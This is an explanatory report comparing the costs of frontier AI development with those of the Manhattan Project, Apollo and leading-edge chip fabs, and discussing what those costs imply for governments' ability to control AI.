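# Capital intensity of frontier AI compared with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and chip fabrication

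## What is capital intensity, and why compare AI with the bomb, the Moon landings and chip factories?

Capital intensity is how much money an activity needs for buildings, machines and development before it yields anything. Steelmaking, for example, is far more capital-intensive than translation. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given date, have become much more capital-intensive in a few years. Their developers fill data centres with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the largest of these sites draw as much power as a city. People have compared the spending with that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Chip factories are another useful comparison because they are among the most expensive things private companies build.

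People draw conclusions from these comparisons about whether governments can control AI. Few governments have built the bomb, and treaties and inspections have had some success in keeping the number low. If AI is expensive in the same way, perhaps governments can limit who has it. But a finished AI model is a set of computer files, and anyone who holds the files can copy them for almost nothing.

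### Three measures that can disagree

Economists often measure capital intensity as capital per worker or per unit of output, but comparing AI with a wartime weapons project requires other measures.

Share of GDP is a year's spending on an activity divided by gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in that year. It shows how large the activity is relative to the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) used it to compare the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which each peaked at about 0.4 per cent.

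Capital expenditure (capex) as a share of revenue is the amount a company or industry spends on long-lived assets in a year, divided by its sales that year. The measure can't be applied to the Manhattan Project, which had no sales.

Entry cost is what a new actor must spend to obtain a capability for the first time, research and failed attempts included.

An invented country with a GDP of $1,000 billion shows how far apart these can come:

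| Activity | Yearly capex | Share of GDP | Yearly revenue | Capex as share of revenue | Entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road haulage | $10 billion | 1% | $100 billion | 10% | $150,000 (one lorry) |
| Self-storage | $1 billion | 0.1% | $2 billion | 50% | $5 million (one warehouse) |
| Jet engines | $0.5 billion | 0.05% | $10 billion | 5% | $10 billion (design, testing, factory) |

Haulage is the most capital-intensive of the three industries by share of GDP, self-storage by share of revenue, and jet engines by entry cost. Haulage takes up twenty times as much of GDP as jet engines do, yet anyone with a bank loan can start a haulage business, while almost nobody can start making jet engines. A large share of GDP may only mean that many people are each buying a lorry, so entry cost is the measure that matters for how many actors can have a technology.

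### How a frontier model gets made and used

A model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the process that sets them. The training software gives the model text with the next word hidden, measures how far off the model's prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later training rewards useful answers and completed tasks.

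Developers measure the work as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. This is roughly the number of chips, times the top speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, times the length of the run. If 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the training of Grok 3, then the most compute-intensive model, at about 4 × 10^26 operations, some twenty times its figure for GPT-4.

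Training produces a file, or a few hundred files, holding the weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the trained model to produce output, called inference, also needs chips, but a single working copy needs a rack of them rather than a building full. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

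A developer pays for training once, up front, and for inference every time somebody uses the model. The copying cost, or the cost of making one more working unit after the first, is close to zero for the weights themselves.

### Coding, or deciding what AI is like

People who forecast the course of a new technology usually start by asking what it resembles. Social scientists call the formal version of this "coding", which is unrelated to programming. A forecaster lists attributes, such as cost, military value and how easily outsiders can see the work, scores the new technology and some past ones on each, and then relies on the histories of the closest matches. If only a handful of governments had those technologies for decades, the forecaster will expect the same of the new one.

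The amount of money and equipment needed to obtain AI can affect which form of governance suits it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The attributes compared include the resources needed to compete, the security risks, and whether the technology has physical assets that someone can control. Vermeer suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on assets that inspectors can monitor. If AI may be very dangerous but is accessible, the kind of governance that developed around genetic engineering might suit it instead.

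These scores are mostly judgement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, and describes the result as its author's qualitative assessment. Sometimes the coding is a single phrase. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that advanced AI would "fall in a category more like nukes than the internet", mainly because of its military importance and partly because of its cost. But in the same essay he warns that China could get such a system by stealing its weights, which is a worry about software, since a nuclear arsenal can't be stolen by copying files. He therefore codes AI both as similar to nuclear weapons and as software, and both seem reasonable.

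### Two chains of reasoning

Most arguments from the cost of AI to the control of AI rest on an inference with several links:

*High cost, therefore few actors, therefore visible chokepoints, therefore governable.*

A chokepoint is an input that every actor needs and few can supply. A technology is "governable" if states, alone or by agreement, can effectively limit who obtains or uses it. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and making it takes large plants that inspectors can visit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found several that apply the same reasoning to AI, with advanced chips in place of fissile material. Electricity use might also reveal a large AI project. Berg and Ho estimated that the chips an American national project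 could assemble by the end of 2027 would draw 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City's average consumption and hard to hide.

Each "therefore" can fail separately. High cost limits the number of actors only if it is an entry cost and stays high. Having few actors does not guarantee visibility either. The Manhattan Project was about as concentrated as a technology can be, yet most of Congress did not know it existed. The last link depends on politics as much as on engineering, because a chokepoint is of little use if the states that hold it will not act together. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from joining them.

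Software suggests a different chain:

*Free copies, therefore many holders, therefore hard to control.*

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread at little cost once someone releases the weights. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Supplying these models requires no physical shipment that could be stopped.

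This reasoning also has weaknesses. Developers can keep weights secret, and anyone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. A copied model also becomes outdated as developers build better ones.

The two chains start from different costs, the cost of entry and the cost of copying, and both starting points can be true. For the bomb, both costs were high. Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it had a weapon. Likewise, a second Moon flight needed a second Saturn V rocket, and a second chip factory needs its own machines. Frontier AI is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, because a spy who steals a model's weights has the finished product.

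The chains may also describe different stages of the same capability. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a capability that only a few rich developers have at first will slowly reach actors with less and less computing power, as chips and training methods improve. On that view, control over chips determines who gets a capability first and when others get it, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. The capability would then be governable only for a while, which is a weaker claim than the nuclear comparison usually suggests.

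### Where the "AI Manhattan Project" comes from

People were discussing a Manhattan Project for AI before any official body took up the idea. Poneman wrote in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* in October 2024 that many people were asking whether the government should launch one, some to speed AI up and others to keep it within safe bounds.

A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defined as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress created the commission to study the security side of trade with China, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.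 They wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the things those companies need, so that American suppliers would fill AI orders first. The Manhattan Project had a similar power in wartime. The recommendation did not include a funding amount.

The Department of Energy then used the analogy repeatedly. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project" at an event with OpenAI, according to the department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He used the phrase again when the department picked four federal sites for AI data centres, and he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" on social media, as The Hill reported in *Trump Energy secretary*. The department descends from the agency that took over the bomb programme in 1946, and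 Oak Ridge, where Wright spoke in February, enriched uranium for that programme.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the same department's programme for applying AI to scientific research. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but committed no funding (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). By July 2026 federal agencies had put over $5 billion into 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

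By then the label covered a race to AGI, a plan to lease federal land for data centres, and a science programme. Berg and Ho tried to define it by three features: the US government starts the project, it pools the computing resources of private companies, and spending on compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Only the last feature concerns capital intensity. Private companies could spend that much without a government project, so AI spending that matched the Manhattan Project's would not show whether a government is in charge.

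### Why these three cases

The Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison because officials keep naming it. It was a secret government weapons project with one goal and one customer. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and the congressional leaders who approved its funding in 1944 did so knowing little about it.

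Hatz collects critics' objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two things differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and ideas of what ambitious policy might look like. That seems right as a defence of reading nuclear history, but it does not help a forecaster who is coding cases. Someone who borrows the outcome of a past case needs the new case to be similar in whatever produced that outcome.

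Apollo cost about the same share of GDP in its peak year as the Manhattan Project, but it was an open, civilian project that the United States pursued largely for prestige against the Soviet Union. Comparing the two therefore shows how projects with roughly the same scale of spending can differ in other ways. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) favour a national AI programme modelled on Apollo, because they expect a secret, military one to lose the public's trust and push China into an arms race. They also doubt that anyone can restrict knowledge that has already spread around the world.

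Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo had to make a profit, however. The Congressional Research Service doubted that they were good models for energy research, partly because the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas a new energy technology has to find buyers. The same doubt applies to AI, whose builders sell to companies and households and answer to investors. A leading-edge fab, a factory that makes the most advanced logic chips of its day, is a better match on this point because chipmaking is a continuing private industry in which each generation of factory has to earn the money for the next. Chipmaking also supplies the chips that AI runs on and is the most discussed chokepoint in AI's supply chain.

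This report includes all three cases because they were expensive. They help show how large AI spending is, but on their own they are poor evidence that high cost keeps a technology under control. Testing that claim would also require looking at cheap technologies and at expensive ones that spread anyway.

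## What did the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost, and what did the money buy?

The United States spent about $2.2 billion on the Manhattan Project between 1942 and 1946. Apollo cost between $19 billion and $26 billion from 1960 to 1973, depending on what is counted. Both figures are in the dollars of the time. People who compare AI with these projects usually quote a share of GDP instead, either 0.4 or 0.9 per cent for the Manhattan Project and 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8 per cent for Apollo. The shares differ mostly because people divide different measures of spending by GDP.

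### The totals

The bomb began as a modest research programme. *The Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, estimates that all federal spending on nuclear fission from 1939 to 1941 came to around $15 million. The first estimate for building a weapon was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1942, President Roosevelt's science advisers were recommending $400 million. The final cost was about fifteen times the first estimate.

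Many accounts put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $2 billion. Stephen Schwartz's 1998 Brookings study of nuclear weapons costs gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, and the $2 billion figure also includes the project's last year. Schwartz excludes the cost of modifying the B-29 bombers that carried the weapons. According to Wellerstein, the B-29 cost about $3 billion to develop and build, making it the most expensive American project of the war.

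Apollo's cost depends on what is counted as part of the programme. The Congressional Research Service uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* rebuilds the accounts from NASA's budget documents and gets $25.8 billion, of which $5.2 billion is ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Adding the robotic Moon probes and Gemini, the two-man flight programme that preceded Apollo, brings the total to $28 billion.

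The $28 billion figure is probably the closest to an entry cost, since NASA could hardly have skipped the earlier steps. Casey Dreier (2026) recounts in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that some scientists worried astronauts would sink into the Moon's surface because so little was known about it. NASA sent 21 robotic missions in seven years to study the surface.

Apollo also stayed closer to its budget than the Manhattan Project did. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) lists a 1966 estimate of $22.7 billion and a final cost of $19.4 billion. But NASA made that estimate five years after Congress first funded the programme, when it knew far more about what the work involved than anyone knew about building the bomb in 1942.

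### When did Manhattan Project spending peak?

The figure of 0.4 per cent of GDP for both projects comes from Deborah Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service. A note under its table gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year and cites the annual spending figures in *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Schwartz cites the same history but gives the peak year as 1944.

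Manhattan Project spending must have peaked in 1944. It reached $100 million a month by the middle of that year, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Wellerstein gives a 1944 average of $2.5 million a day, or about $0.9 billion for the year. Only about $0.3 billion of the $2.2 billion total remained to be spent after December 1945.

The 1946 date is also wrong if it means the fiscal year, which ran from July 1945 to June 1946 and so included the last weeks of the war. Schwartz's total up to August 1945, converted back into dollars of the time, is about $1.75 billion, which leaves $0.45 billion for all later spending. Even with another $0.2 billion for July and August 1945, fiscal 1946 comes to $0.65 billion at most.

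The year looks like a slip, but the percentages look right. American GDP in 1944 was about $225 billion, and $0.9 billion is 0.4 per cent of that. The report's own percentages also fit a war year. If a project takes 0.4 per cent of GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending, federal spending must be around 40 per cent of GDP. It was a little above that in fiscal 1944 and 1945, but had dropped to about a quarter by fiscal 1946.

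The 0.9 per cent figure is a different kind of mistake, because it divides several years of spending by one year's GDP. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a blog post that ranks AI against past American projects, lists the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars and 0.9 per cent of GDP, and describes every figure in its table as spending in a single peak year. But consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since the war, so $36 billion is about $2 billion in 1945 money, which is the cost of the whole project. Dividing that by 1945's GDP of roughly $228 billion gives 0.9 per cent. A full year at the mid-1944 rate of $100 million a month would have been only 0.5 per cent of GDP.

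### Apollo, or all of NASA?

Apollo's funding peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before the first landing. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $3.0 billion that year, out of $4.5 billion for NASA. GDP that fiscal year was about $755 billion, so Apollo's funding was 0.4 per cent of GDP.

Berg and Ho say that 0.8 per cent of GDP went to NASA. That matches the agency's actual outlays in fiscal 1966, about $5.9 billion. The $4.5 billion comes to only 0.6 per cent, and seems to leave out most of NASA's salaries and construction. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* gives 0.7 per cent and lists "Apollo" at $59 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1966, so this is the same $5.9 billion, divided by GDP for the calendar year, which was larger than GDP for the fiscal year.

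So both higher figures are for the whole of NASA. Apollo's share may still be slightly above 0.4 per cent of GDP, because the $3.0 billion excludes its part of NASA's overheads. Dreier estimates that Apollo's spending, including overheads, peaked at roughly $42 billion a year in 2025 dollars. That is about $3.5 billion in 1966 dollars, or a little under 0.5 per cent of GDP.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
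|---|---|---|
| Total, money of the time | $2.2 billion over 5 years | $19.4 billion over 14 years ($25.8 billion with overheads) |
| Average per year | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion ($1.8 billion) |
| Peak year | 1944, about $0.9 billion | Fiscal 1966, $3.0 billion (about $3.5 billion) |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% (just under 0.5%) |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% |

Peak-year spending overstates the typical annual cost of both projects. Each averaged about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year over its lifetime, if Apollo's overheads are included.

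The last row of the table differs because the wartime government was so large. Wellerstein estimates that the bomb took about 0.7% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. That small share probably made the project easier to hide from Congress, whereas Apollo took a visible share of a peacetime budget.

Share of GDP is also a poor measure of a project's demand for particular inputs. According to Wellerstein, the Manhattan Project was estimated in 1943 to be taking more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel. It directly employed over 125,000 people at its peak. Because turnover was high, about 500,000 people worked on it at some point, almost 1 per cent of the civilian labour force.

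### What is that in today's money?

There are two common ways to convert an old cost, and for the Manhattan Project they give answers about ten times apart.

One method is to adjust for prices. The Congressional Research Service used the GDP price index, which covers everything the economy produces, and got $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo in 2008 dollars. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) used a narrower index based on the cost of production labour, since most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars from Schwartz's smaller total. Schwartz's own figure was $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. This nearly matches the Congressional Research Service's figure for the Manhattan Project, despite a smaller starting sum and twelve fewer years of inflation, so his index must rise a good deal faster.

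The choice of index matters more for Apollo. The Planetary Society converts the program's $25.8 billion cost to $309 billion in 2025 dollars using NASA's index for aerospace projects, whose costs have risen faster than prices in general. The GDP price index would give less than $200 billion.

The other way is to apply the project's share of GDP to current GDP. Berg and Ho get $122 billion a year this way for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project at its peak. Their figure of $244 billion a year for the Apollo era again covers all of NASA, and Apollo alone would also come to about $122 billion. Adjusting the $0.9 billion spent on the Manhattan Project in 1944 for consumer prices gives only $16 billion or $17 billion.

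| Method | Manhattan Project, total | Apollo, total |
|---|---|---|
| Money of the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| GDP price index, 2025 dollars | about $32 billion | about $190 billion |
| Specialised index | $30 billion (2012 dollars, production labour) | $309 billion (2025 dollars, aerospace) |
| Same share of GDP today | about $300 billion | about $900 billion |

The second and last rows differ because the economy has grown. The United States now produces nine or ten times as much as it did in 1944, and about five times as much as in 1966.

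Which row to use depends on the question. Price indices are suited to judging whether a company or government could afford to buy the same things today. GDP shares show how much of its output a country was willing to give up, but not what a bomb programme would cost now, since a uranium plant doesn't become ten times more expensive just because the country has got richer. Mixing the two measures is misleading. A company that spends $36 billion on data centres in a year has matched the Manhattan Project's total cost, adjusted for consumer prices, but has used little more than a tenth of 1 per cent of American GDP.

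### What the bomb money bought

Most of the Manhattan Project's money bought factories to make fissile material, which wasn't available in any useful amount. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that works in a bomb. The rest is chemically identical to it, so the project had to separate them by exploiting a tiny difference in weight, over and over again.

Nobody knew which method of separating the lighter uranium atoms would work on a large scale, so the project built plants for several methods at once at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The K-25 plant pushed uranium gas through barriers with extremely fine pores, which the lighter atoms crossed slightly faster. The Y-12 plant used magnets to bend streams of charged uranium atoms, separating the lighter ones from the rest. The project also made plutonium in nuclear reactors at Hanford, Washington.

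In the summer of 1944, when spending was at its peak, the success of the main plants was still in doubt. Y-12 had operating problems, K-25 had no suitable barrier and Hanford was short of uranium fuel. The enrichment plants ended up working in sequence. S-50, a small third plant, raised the uranium-235 content from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent, K-25 raised it to 23 per cent, and Y-12 raised it to an average of 84 per cent.

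Schwartz's table shows how the money had been spent by the end of 1945. Wellerstein adds Hewlett and Anderson's division of the spending into "plant" and "operations". They don't define the terms, but Wellerstein thinks "plant" most likely means construction and other one-off purchases, and "operations" means running costs such as wages and electricity.

| Item | Cost | Share of total | Plant as share of the item |
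|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 enrichment plant, Oak Ridge | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 enrichment plant, Oak Ridge | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | $199 million | 11% | 62% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium and other materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Other research, overhead, heavy water | $134 million | 7% | 76% |
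| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together received over 80 per cent of the money, while Los Alamos, where most of the famous physicists worked, received 4 per cent. The 73 per cent spent on plant is the closest measure of the project's capital spending.

Wellerstein concludes that the Manhattan Project was more an industrial undertaking than a scientific one, and the accounts support this. He draws the same distinction for Germany, whose scientists weren't far behind in their understanding but whose programme never reached the industrial stage. The German army considered building a bomb in early 1942 and decided against a major effort. It judged a bomb feasible but too expensive, risky and slow, and it expected to win the war soon anyway. The entry cost therefore helped keep a capable state out, though Germany might have decided differently if it had expected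 a longer war.

The Manhattan Project cost more because the United States was going first and in a hurry. K-25 and Y-12 accounted for 52 per cent of the total, and the project built both largely because it couldn't wait to find out which was better. Groves put speed ahead of economy to the end. After the first test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, suggested using the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb to make several bombs of a more efficient design. Groves refused because it would take time.

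### What the Apollo money bought

The Planetary Society's accounts divide Apollo's $25.8 billion like this:

| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | $9.4 billion | 36% |
| Spacecraft | $8.1 billion | 31% |
| Development and operations | $3.1 billion | 12% |
| Ground facilities, salaries and overhead | $5.2 billion | 20% |

The Saturn V cost $6.6 billion, about a quarter of the Apollo programme's total. The command and service module, which carried the crew to the Moon and back, cost $3.8 billion, and the lunar module, which landed on the Moon, cost $2.4 billion. These sums cover design and testing as well as the machines that flew. Spending peaked during development and fell as the work moved to building and flying.

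On these figures, permanent buildings and equipment can't have been much more than a fifth of Apollo's cost, because the last line of the table combines them with salaries and overhead. The other lines may include some factory tooling and test equipment. Even so, the share is far below the Manhattan Project's 73 per cent, a difference that spending as a share of GDP doesn't show.

### What was left afterwards

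By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced four bombs. It tested one in New Mexico, dropped two on Japan and had one left over. Schwartz divides the total cost by four and gets $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars, or about $440 million in the dollars of the time.

That is a fair average, but a fifth bomb would have cost much less because the plants were already built. Hewlett and Anderson's figures put all operating costs through the end of 1945 at $508 million, or about $127 million for each of the four bombs. Even this is too high for a fifth bomb, since it includes research and the expense of starting up the plants, and since the plants kept producing after August. Wellerstein says nobody at the time really kept track of the cost of one more weapon, so a better estimate is hard to make. Copying the bomb was clearly much cheaper than inventing it, but only for whoever owned the plants.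 Later nuclear states had to pay for their own plants, at costs that varied widely.

The United States, which already had its plants, could go on making weapons for as long as it paid to run them.

Apollo left much less that could be used to repeat its result. Each Saturn V flew once, and each landing left most of its spacecraft in space or on the Moon. The government stopped after six landings. NASA said in its budget proposal in 1973 that the programme had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." The last Saturn V launched the Skylab space station that year, and the last of the smaller Saturn IB rockets flew in 1975, leaving the United States without the means to land people on the Moon.

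Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, gives some idea of what it costs to recover a lost capability. Dreier puts Apollo's spending up to its first landing in 1969 at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis from 2017 to a first landing in 2028. That is more than a third of Apollo's cost, even though NASA now has launch sites and other facilities from the 1960s, a commercial space industry and detailed knowledge of the lunar surface.

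## What does an advanced chip factory cost, and why do so few firms build them?

A factory that makes the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, costs between $20 billion and $28 billion. Published estimates go above $50 billion, but the higher ones cover more than one factory or include years of running costs. Three companies now build these factories: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Around 2000, more than twenty companies made the most advanced logic chips of the day.

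### What the money buys

A fab turns discs of silicon, called wafers, into chips by building up dozens of patterned layers. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it and etch away the parts the pattern leaves unprotected. A wafer goes through about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. A typical Intel fab has 1,200 production tools that cost millions of dollars each, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Three of the fab's four floors exist only to support the cleanroom where the chips are made.

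Machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a modern fab, according to a Construction Physics analysis cited by Quartz (2026). The share is a little below that range at Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, where equipment accounts for $11 billion and construction for $6 billion.

The most expensive machines are for lithography, the step that projects the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, puts the price of a standard EUV machine at $180 million and that of the newer "high-NA" type, which prints finer detail, at $400 million. Lithography of all kinds accounts for about 20 per cent of a fab's total cost. That is $4 billion for a $20 billion fab, enough for about 22 standard EUV machines if the fab needed no other lithography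 equipment.

A company with the money may still have to wait for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Quartz reports that ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, only slightly more than the 40 or so it sold in 2021.

The building is expensive because it has to keep out particles and vibrations. The most advanced cleanrooms allow no more than ten tiny particles in a cubic metre of air, and gaps in the foundations stop vibrations from reaching the lithography machines. Air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water systems make up nearly two-thirds of the cost of the building, compared with less than a fifth for a house.

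This equipment is useless without a process, the full recipe of steps and machine settings that produces working chips. Engineers label each generation of process with a length, such as 2 nanometres, that no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high output now takes five to seven years, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

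### How much does one fab cost?

LaPedus suggests that an advanced chip factory costs "$55 billion or more", not the popular answer of $20 billion. His figure comes from Terafab, a plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas. But $55 billion is SpaceX's estimate for the "initial phases", and a phase can be as big as an ordinary fab. All the phases together would cost $119 billion.

BCG, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that a fab finished in 2026 would cost $35 billion to $43 billion to build and run for ten years. The estimate assumes that chipmakers would quickly adopt high-NA machines. But 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, citing TSMC's October call with investors, that the company now plans to wait until 2030.

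TSMC's plans for Arizona are a better guide to the price of a single fab. Its earlier commitment of $165 billion was for six fabs, a research centre and two packaging plants, which assemble finished chips into larger units. Even if all the money went to the fabs, they would average $27.5 billion each. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion, which Wei said would probably pay for at least four more plants. That would be at most about $25 billion each.

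| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's typical fab | About $10 billion | One fab, not necessarily leading-edge |
| Samsung, Taylor | At least $17 billion | One site, building and machines |
| Popular answer | $20 billion | One leading-edge fab |
| TSMC, Arizona | At most $27.5 billion | Average of six fabs, with packaging and research included |
| BCG | $35–43 billion | One fab and ten years of running it |
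| Terafab, initial phases | $55 billion | Several phases of one site |

### Does Rock's law still hold?

Rock's law is the rule of thumb that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of the company's board. It is less famous than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

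Quartz puts the cost of a chip factory at about $4 million in the early 1970s and $14 billion in 2015. The table adds the costs that owners announced for some fabs, and compares them with a cost that starts at $4 million in 1972 and doubles exactly every four years.

| Year | Fab | Actual or announced cost | Rock's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | AMD, Dresden | $1.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2010 | TSMC Fab 15, Taichung | About $9 billion | $3 billion |
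| 2015 | Quartz's figure | $14 billion | $7 billion |
| 2018 | TSMC Fab 18, Tainan | About $17 billion | $12 billion |
| 2021 | Samsung, Taylor | $17 billion | $19 billion |
| 2025 | TSMC, Arizona (average) | At most $27.5 billion | $39 billion |

The law fits the half-century as a whole well, since a rise from $4 million to $27.5 billion implies a doubling every 4.2 years. But costs rose faster than that at first and have risen more slowly since. Starting from $14 billion in 2015, the law predicts that a fab would cost more than $90 billion in 2026, whereas the actual cost has roughly doubled.

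The comparison is rough because fabs differ in size and the prices are not adjusted for inflation. Even so, Quartz is wrong to say that TSMC's $165 billion investment in Arizona matches what Rock's law predicts for today, because the law describes the cost of one fab and the $165 billion pays for at least six.

A leading firm's total spending has kept growing at the old pace. TSMC's capex rose from about $8 billion in 2015 to $40.9 billion in 2025, doubling every 4.3 years. It builds more fabs at once than it used to.

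### From more than twenty firms to three

Many of the companies that made leading-edge logic chips around 2000 were electronics firms that designed chips and manufactured them in their own fabs. These firms left the leading edge one at a time. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to stop developing its own most advanced processes. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as a new company, GlobalFoundries. IBM agreed in 2014 to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants. GlobalFoundries abandoned the 7-nanometre generation in 2018. According to LaPedus, Intel, Samsung and TSMC are the firms now increasing production at 2 nanometres. China's chipmakers, which can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, are further behind.

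The usual explanation is that some costs are the same however many chips a firm sells. It has to develop the process, and it has to build at least one fab big enough to be efficient. When those costs rise faster than the market, each firm needs a larger share of the market to recover them:

*Market share needed = fixed cost ÷ (market size × margin)*

Suppose a generation of chips will bring in $100 billion over its life, and firms have a margin of 60 per cent, meaning they keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales after materials, power and other running costs. If entering costs a firm $20 billion, it needs $33 billion of sales to break even, so the market can support three firms. If the next generation costs $40 billion to enter and brings in $120 billion, a firm with the same margin needs $67 billion of sales, more than half the market, so only one can survive.

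If the market had doubled along with the cost, there would still be room for three firms. So high cost alone doesn't explain the exits, and the current boom in AI chips could make room for a new entrant. Most of TSMC's spending also isn't a fixed cost in this sense, because much of it goes on extra fabs to meet demand.

Firms also share the fixed costs by using foundries such as TSMC, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. In an analysis quoted by Conversable Economist, Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga argue that foundries keep their machines busy and spread the cost of research by combining orders from many customers. Nvidia can therefore design AI chips without owning a fab. This model makes it much cheaper to start a chip design company, but it also moves orders from many small manufacturers to a few large ones.

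Intel shows how hard it is to compete without those orders. Tom's Hardware reports that its foundry division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, but only $307 million of that came from outside customers. TSMC earned about $62 billion that year from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes alone. Intel has made further work on its next process, 14A, conditional on finding outside customers. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) suggests Intel may be finding them, since it has raised its own 2026 capex from $18 billion to $20 billion.

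Counting three firms probably overstates the competition. TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Samsung can draw on profits from memory chips, and Intel has the support of the US government, so neither has to recover its costs from advanced logic chips alone.

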